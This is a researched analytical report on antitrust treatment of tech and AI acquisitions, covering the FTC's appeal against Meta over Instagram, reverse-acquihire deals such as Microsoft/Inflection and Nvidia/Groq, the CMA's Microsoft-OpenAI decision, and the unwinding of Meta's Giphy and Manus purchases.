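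Economists call this the Cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 Supreme Court case about the packaging material. *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics in Support of Reversal* (2026), filed in the appeal, argues that Boasberg committed it. If the purchases had let Meta keep a monopoly, its apps would already have been worse than they would have been under competition, and some people would have turned to TikTok for that reason.

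Boasberg had considered the fallacy, and pointed out that it wouldn't affect the evidence from outages and that users hardly mind adverts. People who saw no adverts spent only 7% more time on Facebook, while Meta estimated that Facebook users who had downloaded TikTok used Facebook 17% to 26% less because of it. Showing somewhat fewer adverts would therefore not have kept many people from TikTok.

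The economics professors interpret the 7% differently. If users barely respond to adverts, Meta gives up little by showing more, which is consistent with monopoly power. They add that several markets can exist at once, as light beer can be a market within the market for all beer, so Meta could compete with TikTok over video and still have a monopoly over sharing with friends.

The point about the 7% is a good one, because that figure fits either account. Boasberg also argued that the fallacy is a danger only if Meta is in fact a monopolist, but this is circular, because the test was supposed to establish whether it is one. Still, the FTC had to prove its case, and it never showed how good the apps would have been with more competition.

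### The date at which power counts

Boasberg wrote that personal social networking may have been a separate market in 2012 and 2014, when Facebook made its purchases, or in 2020, when the FTC sued. By the time of the trial it no longer was, so the outcome could depend on which date the court used.

Boasberg began with section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows the agency to go straight to federal court. The FTC can sue when it has "reason to believe" that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, but it can win a permanent order only after "proper proof". Boasberg read this as requiring proof that the violation is still happening or is about to happen. Since monopolisation requires monopoly power, the FTC had to show that Meta had that power at the time of the trial.

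Old acquisitions could still be challenged, because Boasberg had accepted in 2021 that a company could be breaking the law by keeping a business it bought long ago. But keeping Instagram could be monopolisation only while Meta remained a monopolist.

After the trial, the FTC argued that monopoly power at the time of purchase could be enough. It said the court should be able to repair the damage if Meta had broken the law in the past and the violation was still harming competition. Boasberg replied that this might be a sensible system but was not the one Congress had created.

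Koenig (2026) reported in *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing* that, on appeal, the FTC has concentrated on the date of the suit. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Meta, summarises the FTC's argument before disputing it. According to the brief, the FTC argues that the words "is violating" control when it may bring a case, that the Sherman Act controls what it must then prove, and that later changes in the market matter only when the court chooses a remedy.

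The best argument for the FTC's position is that Boasberg's rule would give companies a strong reason to drag out litigation. Suppose a purchase earns the buyer an extra $300 million a year until a new competitor appears ten years later, and the case comes to trial in year 13. Under Boasberg's rule the buyer wins and keeps the $3 billion, since the Supreme Court held in 2021 that section 13(b) does not let the FTC recover money. Texas, 27 other states and the District of Columbia, which support the FTC on appeal, also warn that defendants could escape liability by delaying the verdict.

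Meta's side relies mainly on the wording of the law. The Supreme Court noted in 2021 that Congress had not written "has violated". That year the FTC asked Congress to add those words, and the House of Representatives agreed but the Senate did not act. In 2024, the D.C. Circuit, which is now hearing the appeal, read a similarly worded law on foreign agents as excluding past conduct. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also argues that breaking up a company cannot end a violation that is already over, and that the FTC could have asked for a temporary order if it feared delay.

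Meta has the stronger argument on wording, but the precedents do not fully settle it. In the 2024 case, the conduct had ended years before the government sued, and the Supreme Court case was about money. Neither involved the kind of violation the FTC alleges here, one that existed on the day of the suit but had faded by the trial.

Even if the FTC won the argument about the date, it could still lose the case. Boasberg said only that the narrower market may have existed in 2020, and TikTok already had 93 million monthly users in the United States that September. The agency would still have to prove that Meta had a monopoly at that date, then persuade a court that a break-up would help now.

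The FTC announced its appeal on 20 January 2026 and filed its opening brief in May. Meta answered on 20 August, calling the agency's reading of the law unprecedented, according to MLex's *Meta urges US appeals court to affirm win in FTC's monopolization case* (2026). The court had not scheduled oral argument by late August. In early October, the FTC again urged the court to revive the case, as MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reported. Observers quoted by Law360 (2026) expected the judgment to be hard to overturn. One reason is that market definition is largely a question of fact, and appeal courts usually defer to the trial judge on those.

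### Instagram's growth as evidence for both sides

By the time of the trial, about 225 million Americans used Instagram each month, close to Facebook's 240 million. Meta argued that its purchases had been good for consumers, citing the features and investment it had brought to the apps. The FTC argued that Meta had removed a competitor. Instagram co-founder Kevin Systrom testified that Zuckerberg had held back resources from the app after the purchase because he saw it as a threat to Facebook.

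Reels supports parts of both accounts. When Meta withheld the feature from a test group, the users who had it spent 48% more time on Instagram. An independent Instagram might not have been able to afford Reels, which cost Meta billions. But Meta built Reels because TikTok was taking its users, so the improvement came from competition with an app Meta did not own.

Boasberg found it impossible to believe that people would prefer the Facebook and Instagram of ten years ago. That comparison cannot show whether the purchase was good for users, because an independent Instagram would have changed too. He accepted that the apps might still be worse than they would have been with more competition, but said direct proof against an "unknown counterfactual" was elusive. In his view, that possibility mattered only if the FTC first proved a monopoly. Like the British re-examination, the trial left open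 what Instagram would have become.

TikTok's success gives some support to both sides. Like Snapchat's, it makes Instagram's growth without Facebook's help more plausible. It also means that buying Instagram did not close the market permanently. But TikTok reached the United States six years after the Instagram deal, and users and advertisers may have lost out in the meantime.

### What this means for an AI lab

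The judgment on Instagram came thirteen years after the purchase. The FTC took eight years to sue, and the case lasted nearly five more. If an agency sued in early 2027 over a lab bought in 2017, a case of the same length would reach judgment around the end of 2031, with the appeal still to come. Boasberg's 2021 and 2022 rulings on whether to dismiss the case did not mention TikTok, which by 2025 was Meta's fiercest competitor. AI products have also changed quickly, so the market described in a complaint might look out of date by the trial.

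The date rule applies only when the FTC sues in federal court. The agency's internal procedure covers a company that "has been or is" using unfair methods of competition. The Justice Department sues under the Sherman and Clayton Acts, which do not contain the "is violating" condition. In the 1957 du Pont case, the Supreme Court judged the old shareholding under section 7 of the Clayton Act by its likely effects at the time of the suit. Section 7 also doesn't require a monopoly, so it would probably be the better way to challenge the purchase of a lab.

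State governments have less time than the federal government to challenge an acquisition. In 2021, Boasberg dismissed a parallel suit by state attorneys general over Facebook's purchases because they had waited too long, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2023.

The FTC's earlier clearance did not stop its case from going to trial, and Boasberg did not rely on the clearance in ruling against the agency. But it gave Meta's supporters an argument. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks D.C. Circuit to Reject FTC’s Implausible Antitrust Accusation Against Meta* (2026) accuses the agency of "regulator's remorse", and the Chamber argues that companies hire and invest on the understanding that a completed deal is final. If no authority had examined the purchase of a lab, the buyer could not argue that officials had already approved it, but the authority would have no file from the time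 and would have to reconstruct what the lab might have become.

Delay also makes a remedy harder. Before the FTC sued, Hemphill advised it to seek a preliminary order before Meta combined its messaging services, because combining them would make a break-up more difficult. An agency that wanted a lab to become independent again would also need to seek such an order at the start of the case, before the buyer had absorbed the lab.

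## Competition authorities and AI deals built on hiring and licences

In a reverse acquihire, the key staff move to the buyer at the start, whereas a buyer that acquires a whole company may take months to absorb its staff. The key staff's old company keeps its name, its legal existence and usually its product. An authority that wants to intervene must first show that a merger has taken place. The most detailed rulings on this point concern Microsoft's March 2024 deal with the AI start-up Inflection, which the British, German and EU authorities examined.

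### What Microsoft paid for

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in 2022 with the scientist Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman, an investor who sat on Microsoft's board. The company developed its own foundation models, which are AI models trained on vast amounts of data and adaptable to many tasks. It used them to run Pi, a free chatbot meant to be a friendly companion.

On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman and Simonyan. Most of Inflection's 70 employees went with them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024). The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) describes four agreements that accompanied the job offers:

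- Microsoft paid for a licence to Inflection's intellectual property. The licence was non-exclusive, so Inflection could keep using the technology and license it to others.
- Microsoft paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive any legal claims over the hiring.
- Microsoft enlarged an existing line of credit to Inflection and relaxed the limits on its use.
- Some of the hired staff agreed to give Inflection technical support for a transitional period.

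The CMA redacted the amounts Microsoft paid. Reuters' *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* (2024) put the total at about $650 million and reported that Inflection was using the licence fee to pay some of its investors 1.5 times what they had invested. Press reports cited in Silicon UK's *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff* split the total into $620 million for the licence and $30 million for the waiver. Buying Inflection outright at that price would probably have required a US merger filing.

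### When a team counts as a business

British merger law applies when two "enterprises" come under common ownership or control. An enterprise is all or part of a business's activities. In a 2015 case about the ferry company SeaFrance, the UK Supreme Court distinguished an enterprise from "bare assets". A buyer has only bare assets if it could have acquired the same thing by hiring people and buying equipment separately on the open market.

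A restaurant that advertises for ten cooks gets people who have never worked together, while one that takes on a rival's whole kitchen staff, along with the recipes and next season's menu, can open the next evening and serve the rival's food.

Microsoft argued that Inflection's employees had resigned one by one and accepted individual offers, that no offer depended on anyone else accepting, and that some people had stayed or gone elsewhere. It said it wanted the licence only so that its new staff could use what they knew without being sued. It also said that Inflection still owned Pi and all its technology, and could do what it liked with them.

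The CMA thought Microsoft had obtained a team with established projects and shared ways of working, which could start on Microsoft's products immediately and was continuing Inflection's work on consumer AI. Models go out of date quickly unless people keep developing them, so the CMA considered the development team the core of any such business. It held that acquiring this team and its know-how would have counted as acquiring a business even without the licence from Inflection, and that the licence strengthened the case. Although Microsoft made offers to staff individually, it made none until Inflection had signed a waiver, and the vast majority of the staff moved.

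This reasoning is strong when nearly all the staff move to the buyer. It is harder to apply when a buyer hires two founders and a few researchers, because the authority must show that the people who left can carry on part of the old business. The CMA set no minimum number of staff.

The deal also had to meet a size test. Inflection's turnover was too small, so the CMA used share of supply, which it measured by visits to chatbot websites in the UK in February 2024. Microsoft and Inflection together had 60% to 70%, of which Inflection contributed at most 5 percentage points. The CMA included ChatGPT in Microsoft's share on the grounds that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. ChatGPT presumably accounted for most of the total, so a buyer without a stake in a leading chatbot could have hired the same team without meeting the test. Microsoft's deal would probably meet the newer hybrid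 test anyway.

The CMA nearly ran out of time as well. It had four months from 19 March and opened its formal investigation on 16 July, a few days before the deadline. It could finish only because the companies had agreed to an extension and because their failure to comply with formal requests for information had paused the deadline for about a month.

### Why the CMA cleared the deal

On 4 September 2024 the CMA cleared the deal at phase 1, finding no realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition. A phase 1 clearance is firmer than one at phase 2, which can leave a real suspicion of harm.

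Pi performed about as well as many rival chatbots on general tests, but it had few users and had not managed to gain more or keep those it had. Its selling point was emotional intelligence. Competitors did not see this as a threat, and the CMA thought they could copy any feature that became popular. Inflection had also begun to offer its models to businesses, but none of the potential customers who had looked at them named a feature that made them more attractive than established suppliers' models.

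This is good evidence about Pi but weaker evidence about the team, which the CMA had just described as the core of the business. A team can be worth much more than its first product, and Microsoft made Suleyman head of its whole consumer AI division. The same people might have built something better with another company's money. The CMA compared the deal with the conditions before it, because nobody had submitted evidence for a different counterfactual. It also expected Inflection to have significant difficulty winning customers. Its conclusion may well be right, but it did not examine in depth who else might have funded or hired the team.

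### The same deal in Brussels and Bonn

Microsoft's deal with Inflection fell below the EU's thresholds, so seven member states asked the European Commission to review it under Article 22. The Dutch competition authority, the ACM, was concerned that Microsoft had eliminated an innovative new entrant. Clifford Chance's *Taking over employees can be subject to merger control* (2024) explains that the Commission also regarded the agreements as a merger, partly because Inflection had announced a switch to a different business. After the Illumina judgment limited such referrals, all seven states withdrew their requests, and on 18 September 2024 the Commission announced that it would take no decision.

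The case passed to Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, which can review a deal worth more than €400 million if the target has substantial operations in Germany. In *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), the authority concluded that Microsoft had in effect taken over Inflection for more than that amount, but that Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had too few German users. It dropped the case in November 2024 without assessing the deal's effect on competition.

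All three authorities treated the deal as a merger, but only the CMA assessed whether it did any harm. In Europe, the size of the target was a bigger obstacle to review than the form of the deal. Wolters Kluwer's *Microsoft/Inflection* supports a proposal to let the German test take account of users a start-up is very likely to gain. That would help with a fast-growing chatbot but would do little in the case of a research lab that had no users and planned none.

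### Microsoft and OpenAI

In March 2025, the CMA decided that it had no power to review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested over $13 billion. It did review Microsoft's deal for Inflection's team and licence, which cost a twentieth as much. The outcomes differed because of the test of control, which the CMA sets out in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025).

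British law recognises three levels of control over a company. The lowest is material influence, such as the ability to block some of the company's plans. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine its commercial policy in practice. The highest is a controlling interest, which usually means a majority of votes. Moving up a level counts as a new merger, but gaining more control within a level does not.

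Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since its first investment, of $1 billion, in July 2019. The four-month deadline for reviewing that investment had long passed, so the CMA could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

There was considerable evidence that Microsoft could put pressure on OpenAI. It was OpenAI's largest investor, had for years been its exclusive supplier of computing power, and held an exclusive licence to much of its technology. But Microsoft had no right to appoint a director, and OpenAI had made a deal with Apple and raised money from new investors. In January 2025 the two companies changed their contract to let OpenAI get more of its computing power elsewhere. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI but not the power to determine its policy.

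The investigation began because of events in November 2023, when the board of the non-profit that controls OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice. It then announced that it had hired Altman and offered jobs to any OpenAI employee who wanted one. Most of the staff threatened to accept unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned, and within days Altman was back and the board largely replaced. The CMA judged that Microsoft had influenced these events but not driven them, since OpenAI's own executives and staff had organised the pressure on the board. It also accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support.

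The reasoning in the Inflection case suggests that the CMA could have treated the staff's move as a merger if it had actually happened. The threat alone did not count as one, but it helped to overturn the board's decision. This also matters for safety governance, which the CMA had no reason to consider. A board's power to dismiss a lab's chief executive is much weaker if a rich company is ready to employ everyone who objects, even when that company has no vote on the board.

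The rule about levels leaves a gap in the review of deals with young labs. The CMA did not investigate in 2019 because OpenAI was selling nothing in the UK and the industry was at an early stage. When Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note about its $10 billion investment of 2023, the CMA declined to investigate because Microsoft had probably had material influence since 2019. The CMA could therefore have reviewed the growth of Microsoft's influence only in 2019, when there was the least to examine.

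The length of the inquiry may also have affected the result. The CMA first asked for comments in December 2023 and opened its formal investigation only the day before it announced its decision, according to its case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). *Open and shut*, a note by the law firm Macfarlanes, raises the possibility that the companies changed their terms partly in response to the inquiry. If so, the CMA obtained a looser partnership without a ruling, but its decision does not oblige the companies to keep it that way.

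The CMA's head of mergers warned against reading the decision as a "clean bill of health", the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe* reported, while critics linked the decision to political pressure on the agency. The decision can be justified on legal grounds alone, but the CMA accepted that no "bright line" separates material influence from de facto control, so it could have decided either way.

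### The FTC's study of cloud partnerships

American officials studied similar arrangements without bringing a case. In January 2024 the FTC ordered companies to provide documents on three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google each with Anthropic. The investments came to more than $20 billion, and the FTC noted that all three cloud companies also build their own AI models. Its staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

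The cloud companies had obtained a share of the developers' equity and revenue, and certain consultation, control and exclusivity rights. The partners shared important resources and information, and the developers had to spend large sums on their investors' cloud services, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC report on AI sector illuminates future enforcement*.

The spending terms can reduce the net cost of an investment. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a lab that must spend $3 billion of it on the investor's servers. The investor's net cost is $1 billion plus the cost of running those servers, and competing cloud companies lose the chance to sell the lab $3 billion of computing.

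FTC staff thought the partnerships might affect other companies' access to computing power and engineers. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, agreed with only part of their report. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he stressed that AI could drive innovation and economic growth.

### The American inquiries of 2026

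Ferguson, by then the FTC's chairman, blamed acquihires on aggressive enforcement under President Biden when he announced the agency's review of the practice in January 2026, according to Singh's *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals*. The article also noted that no authority had yet unwound any of the recent deals.

On 4 February, Senators Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal urged the FTC and the Justice Department to block or reverse any such deals that broke the law. Most of this table comes from their letter, published by Warren's office (2026).

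| Company | Buyer and date | What the buyer obtained | Inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (models and a chatbot) | Microsoft, March 2024 | Licence, most of the staff | FTC |
| Adept (AI developer) | Amazon, June 2024 | Licence, co-founders | FTC, informal |
| Character.AI (chatbots) | Google, August 2024 | Licence, co-founders | Justice Department |
| Scale AI (training data) | Meta, June 2025 | 49% stake, chief executive and other staff | None cited |
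| Windsurf (coding assistant) | Google, July 2025 | Licence, co-founders, research team | None cited |
| Groq (chips) | Nvidia, December 2025 | Licence, founder, president and other staff | Justice Department |

The largest of these deals do not involve research labs, but they are still useful evidence of how American authorities treat this kind of deal. Meta paid more than $14 billion for its stake in Scale AI, which labels and supplies data. Nvidia agreed to pay a reported $20 billion ($17 billion, according to Reuters) to Groq, which designs chips for inference, or running trained AI models.

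The senators rely on the rule against structuring a deal to avoid notification, which requires officials to ignore such a structure and look at the substance of the transaction. An agency must therefore prove that the deal was structured to avoid the filing and that it was in substance a purchase the company would have had to report. It does not have to prove that the deal harmed competition, which is a separate question under section 7 of the Clayton Act.

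The Justice Department opened an inquiry into the Groq deal soon after Nvidia announced it, and has since sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Officials could seek fines but are unlikely to force Nvidia to unwind the deal, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, which summarised a September 2026 *New York Times* report. Nvidia called the deal an example of the American system rewarding entrepreneurs and benefiting consumers. The inquiry had no reported outcome as of late October.

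According to The Next Web, the case is difficult because a non-exclusive licence does not transfer control of a company. In a March letter to Nvidia, released by Senator Warren's office (2026), the senators had already argued that other companies have much less reason to license Groq's designs once the people who improve them work for Nvidia. That matches the CMA's view that AI technology loses its value without the team behind it. If both are right, a non-exclusive licence can be nearly exclusive in practice.

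Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, shows what an authority can do when it starts before a deal closes. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to pay $12.9 billion for the company and expects to close the deal in the first half of 2027. The Justice Department was asking whether Nvidia would control a key distribution point for AI and could use it to hurt rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Unlike in the Groq deal, where the founder had already changed employers, officials can ask these questions while Hugging Face is still independent and, if the answers worry them, ask a court to stop the sale.

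### Evasion or ordinary hiring

The senators describe these deals as mergers in all but name, and the payments support that description. A company that only hires a competitor's staff owes the competitor's shareholders nothing, but Microsoft's money gave some of Inflection's investors a profit, as a takeover would have done. Nvidia has also used this structure repeatedly, including in a 2025 deal with the chip-networking company Enfabrica. It also paid the AI company Poolside $6 billion for a licence and hired 109 of its staff.

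Companies can have other reasons to choose this form. Microsoft told the CMA that it did not want Pi, its users or its brand, because it already had a chatbot. The CMA found that internal documents supported this explanation "to an extent" but also pointed to further motives, which the CMA blacked out. The FTC's data on hiring events also showed that the practice predates the AI boom.

Ferguson accepts that companies were avoiding review, but he blames the review itself. If enforcement under Biden had been the main cause, the deals should have become rarer after January 2025. Instead, Scale AI, Windsurf, Enfabrica and Groq all made such deals later that year. Companies may still have feared the agencies, or they may have learned that the structure was quick and that nobody had punished it.

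The payment to investors is also the best argument for leaving the deals alone, because researchers can resign at any time. Suppose investors have put $100 million into a lab that would be worth $10 million without its team. If the buyer pays $150 million for a licence, the investors make a profit. If treating the licence as a merger would delay it by a year, the buyer may instead hire the same people and pay the lab nothing. The harm to competition would be the same, and the investors would lose $90 million. The threat of a lawsuit discourages such hiring, but Microsoft reportedly paid only $30 million for Inflection to waive its legal claims.

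Banning a deal of this kind stops staff from taking a better job, which academics writing for Wolters Kluwer regard as a serious interference with the freedom to choose an employer. They also see a danger in allowing these deals. If a few large companies absorb the start-ups that compete for specialists, those specialists will have fewer places to go and less power to bargain over pay. The CMA looked only at products, and the academics think authorities should examine labour markets as well. The talent-hoarding model describes a further harm, in which a buyer may hire a team mainly to deny it to a rival.

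Even an authority that found harm would struggle to repair it, because selling a team of researchers is pointless if they can resign the next day. The same academics suggest that Microsoft could have been required to lend some of Inflection's former staff to a competitor for a fee, for perhaps three years, until the competitor was established. But a competitor seems unlikely to share its plans with people who are due to return to Microsoft. Their other proposals look easier to apply, such as making the buyer license the team's later inventions on fair terms or waive clauses that stop staff from joining rivals.

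None of this is a strong reason to exempt the deals from review. A hiring deal can benefit staff and investors and still remove a competitor, and an authority cannot tell whether it has done so without reviewing the deal. The CMA's formal investigation of the Inflection deal took seven weeks and ended in clearance.

### The companies left behind

Inflection survived as a different business, supplying models to companies, including through Microsoft's cloud. It appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, on the day of the announcement. In August 2024 it limited the number of messages that free users could send to Pi, to save computing power, and let them export their data. Microsoft presented this to the CMA as proof that Inflection still controlled Pi's future, though it also suggests that Pi's prospects were poor.

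Studies that check whether an acquired product is still on offer would have counted Pi as a survivor at that point, although most of the people who made it had left. A safety board or charter binds the company that adopted it, so staff who resign and join the buyer work under the buyer's rules instead. A reverse acquihire can therefore remove researchers from a lab's safety governance without anyone breaking or amending a commitment.

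According to the senators, Scale AI cut 200 employees and ended work with 500 contractors within weeks of Meta's investment, and Google, its largest customer, left along with many others because they now saw Scale AI as part of a competitor. Cognition, another maker of AI coding tools, bought Windsurf's remaining business in the same month that Google hired Windsurf's founders.

Groq has been trying to raise $650 million to rebuild around the staff who stayed. Before the deal, OpenAI had reportedly been considering Groq's chips as an alternative to Nvidia's for some kinds of work. Those talks ended after the announcement, the senators wrote, and OpenAI later agreed to buy a large amount of inference capacity from Nvidia.

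## Completed deals that were reversed: Giphy and Manus

Authorities have rarely made a large technology company give up a business it had already bought and begun to absorb, but Meta has had to do so twice. In 2023, on the CMA's orders, it sold Giphy, a library of short looping videos. In 2026, on the Chinese government's orders, it gave up Manus, which makes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks such as research or coding for a user). Neither is a research lab, but both depended heavily on their staff.

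### Why the CMA objected to Giphy

Meta, then called Facebook, completed its purchase of Giphy on 15 May 2020 for $315 million. Giphy ran a GIF search engine that apps such as Snapchat, TikTok and Instagram used for free. Since 2017 it had earned money in the United States by charging brands to show their GIFs first in search results. Meta required Giphy to close that business as part of the deal, according to the CMA's *Completed acquisition by Facebook, Inc (now Meta Platforms, Inc) of Giphy, Inc* (2021).

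American officials received no merger filing for Giphy. Before the sale, Giphy had paid its shareholders a dividend that took its assets below the level at which a filing was required, according to research by Martínez that Spiegel cites in *The Facebook-Giphy merger* (2025). British law did not require Meta to notify the CMA either, but the CMA could review the deal under the share of supply test because Meta and Giphy together had 50% to 60% of searches on the apps and websites where British users find and share GIFs. Meta objected that Giphy did business only in the United States.

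The CMA believed the purchase had removed a possible competitor in advertising. Giphy had hoped to sell its advertising abroad, including in Britain, and Meta had nearly half of the British market for display advertising (adverts that appear alongside other content). Under its 2021 guidelines, the CMA did not have to prove that Giphy would have succeeded. It argued that the chance that Giphy would succeed pushed Meta and others to improve their own services.

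The CMA also thought Meta could harm rival social networks by cutting them off from Giphy or by demanding more data about their users in exchange for access. The only close alternative was Tenor, which Google owned. If Snapchat's GIFs got worse, some of its users would spend more time elsewhere, most likely on Meta's apps, which accounted for 73% of the time British people spent on social media in 2020.

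In November 2021, the CMA ordered Meta to sell Giphy. Meta appealed to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, which dismissed five of its six grounds in June 2022, according to the CMA's *Summary of Remittal Final Report* (2022). It upheld the sixth, ruling that the CMA should have let Meta's advisers see evidence it had blacked out of its findings. The CMA reconsidered the case, came to the same conclusions in October 2022 and ordered the sale again. Meta completed it on 23 June 2023, just over three years after buying Giphy.

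### Rebuilding Giphy for sale

A hold-separate order requires a buyer to run the acquired business separately while an authority investigates. The CMA imposed one on 9 June 2020, 25 days after the purchase, but Meta had already absorbed much of Giphy. Nearly all of Giphy's staff had moved to Meta contracts that promised them Meta shares in later years. About forty sales staff had not joined Meta, Giphy's former shareholders had taken its spare cash, and Meta ran its payroll and some of its accounts.

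Giphy's software was much easier to separate from Meta than its staff were. Giphy still owned its code and library, so the CMA only had to make sure that Meta deleted the copy on its own server. But the CMA accepted that it could not force the 106 people on Meta contracts to leave, and Giphy's managers pointed out that people who had been willing to join Meta might not want to join an unknown buyer.

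To get staff to move with Giphy, the CMA required Meta to compensate them for the shares they would lose and to offer more if necessary. Meta had to do this before the sale so that bidders could see who would come with the business. The CMA also expected the sale terms to stop Meta from rehiring these staff for a time, and Giphy would have to replace anyone who refused to move.

Giphy also needed money, because it no longer had any revenue. The CMA expected it to lose between $94 million and $117 million before it broke even. Before the merger, Giphy had expected to lose about $30 million, so the CMA told Meta to provide the difference, at least $75 million. Meta argued that this would leave Giphy better off than before the purchase. The CMA replied that a company that closes a deal without notifying the regulator takes the risk of having to pay to undo it.

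### The price paid and the price received

Shutterstock, which sells stock images and video, bought Giphy for $53 million, about a sixth of what Meta had paid, according to Shutterstock's *Form 8-K* (2023). Meta also agreed to cover up to $123.5 million in pay, bonuses and lost shares to keep Giphy's staff, and signed a two-year contract to keep using Giphy's content. After allowing for the staff payments, Shutterstock recorded a net purchase price of minus $6.0 million, which means Meta had in effect paid it to take the company.

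The CMA's order did not cause all of the fall in price. Investors had valued Giphy at $600 million in 2016, so it had lost almost half its value before Meta bought it, and Giphy told the CMA that younger people found GIFs embarrassing. But the order probably lowered the price too. The CMA had ruled out buyers with market power in display advertising, and Spiegel suggests that other social networks may have stayed away for fear of another investigation. Shutterstock later recorded a gain of $50.3 million because it estimated that the business was worth more than it had paid.

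Giphy had also spent three years waiting. From 1 January 2023 until its sale, it earned nothing and had costs of $50.1 million. The order had kept the company in existence, but its advertising business never restarted under Meta.

### Economists on the Giphy decision

Spiegel, an economist at Tel Aviv University, doubts the CMA's theory about advertising. Giphy earned an estimated $27.5 million a year from adverts, while Meta earned more than $84 billion. Meta's apps accounted for more than half of the traffic from apps that used Giphy, so Meta could have weakened Giphy by dropping it. He also thinks another company would probably have bought Giphy if Meta hadn't, as Google had bought Tenor. If that buyer had been a social network, the purchase might have raised similar concerns.

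The revenue comparison is weak evidence on its own, since Instagram had no revenue when Facebook bought it. Spiegel accepts that British officials now look far too cautious about Instagram and Waze, but he thinks GIFs were an add-on that could never have mattered as much. That seems right, although the CMA's theory didn't require Giphy to become another Instagram.

He finds the theory about rival networks more plausible. Giphy was free, so cutting off a rival would have cost Meta little, and Meta did not challenge this finding on appeal. At least one platform stopped using Giphy after the purchase because it feared Meta would collect data on its users, much as customers left Scale AI after Meta invested in it.

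Spiegel questions whether a sale was the only solution. Meta had offered to keep Giphy open to everyone on the old terms, and an Austrian court cleared the deal on similar conditions. The CMA rejected the offer because Meta would still decide how Giphy developed and would favour its own apps. Spiegel thinks such a promise could work for a product as simple as Giphy. Nobody can use the Austrian conditions to test this, because the British order soon forced Meta to sell Giphy.

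He also worries that the decision will discourage founders who hope to sell to a large company. The estimates he cites from Eisfeld suggest that the harm depends on how widely authorities block acquisitions. Banning all purchases of software start-ups would reduce the number of new companies by 8% to 20% in less profitable markets, but blocking only those by large strategic buyers would increase that number by more than 4%.

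### Meta and Manus

Butterfly Effect, a start-up founded in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched Manus in March 2025. That summer the company moved the business to Singapore and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). By December, Manus had annualized revenue of more than $100 million.

Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025. Most reports put the price at a little over $2 billion, though Telecompaper's *Manus to separate from Meta following China adjudication* gives $2.5 billion. According to Fortune (2025), Meta said that no Chinese investors would keep a stake and that Manus would stop operating in China.

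Neither step satisfied the Chinese government. In January 2026, the commerce ministry said it would assess whether the deal complied with rules on technology exports and outbound investment. In April, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, announced that a security review had prohibited the purchase, and ordered the companies to undo it, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026). Meta said the deal fully complied with the law.

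Meta began to separate Manus from its own business at the start of June. It barred Manus and its staff from its internal data systems and stopped its own employees from using Manus for internal projects, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). Employees were told in a memo to move existing projects to Meta's systems.

Reports of the buyback give different figures. Stan wrote that Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion. A week later, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) gave a price of $2 billion and said the buyers would include the company's early investors HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent. Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. The two figures could both be correct if the founders had to raise only part of the price. If the investors' plan went ahead,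 Manus would again have some of the Chinese owners that Meta had promised to remove.

On 11 August, Manus told users that it was becoming independent again. It said it would delete data that some of them had created since the day of Meta's purchase, to comply with rules "in specific parts of the world", which it did not name. Those users had to back up their work and lost access to their accounts for about two days during the deletion on 23 and 24 August. On 1 September, Manus announced that it had formally resumed independent operations under its founding team. It did not say who owned the company or what they had paid.

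### The two reversals compared

| | Giphy | Manus |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ground | Competition | National security |
| Daily operations separated | 25 days after closing, by order | About five months after closing |
| First order to reverse the deal | 18 months after closing | About four months after closing |
| Left Meta | 37 months after closing | Eight months after closing |
| Buyer | Shutterstock, with CMA approval | Founders and early investors, according to reports |
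| Meta's purchase price | $315 million | $2 billion to $2.5 billion |
| Price on leaving Meta | $53 million, with Meta paying to keep staff | $1 billion to $2 billion in reported plans |
| Main losses | Advertising business, sales team, three years of growth | Some users' data, eight months of independence |

China acted faster partly because an authority that blocks a deal for national security reasons doesn't have to forecast what the target would have become. That forecast took up much of the CMA's report of more than 380 pages. Meta also fought the CMA through two rounds of appeals, first over the hold-separate order and then over the sale. The CMA's slower process gave outsiders reasons they could examine and dispute, as Spiegel did.

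In both cases, the authority acted on a sale between companies based in other countries. The CMA based its jurisdiction on Giphy's British users. Beijing intervened in the sale of Manus even though the company had moved its headquarters to Singapore and promised to leave the Chinese market. Moving a lab abroad before selling it may therefore not protect the sale from a government that considers the technology its own.

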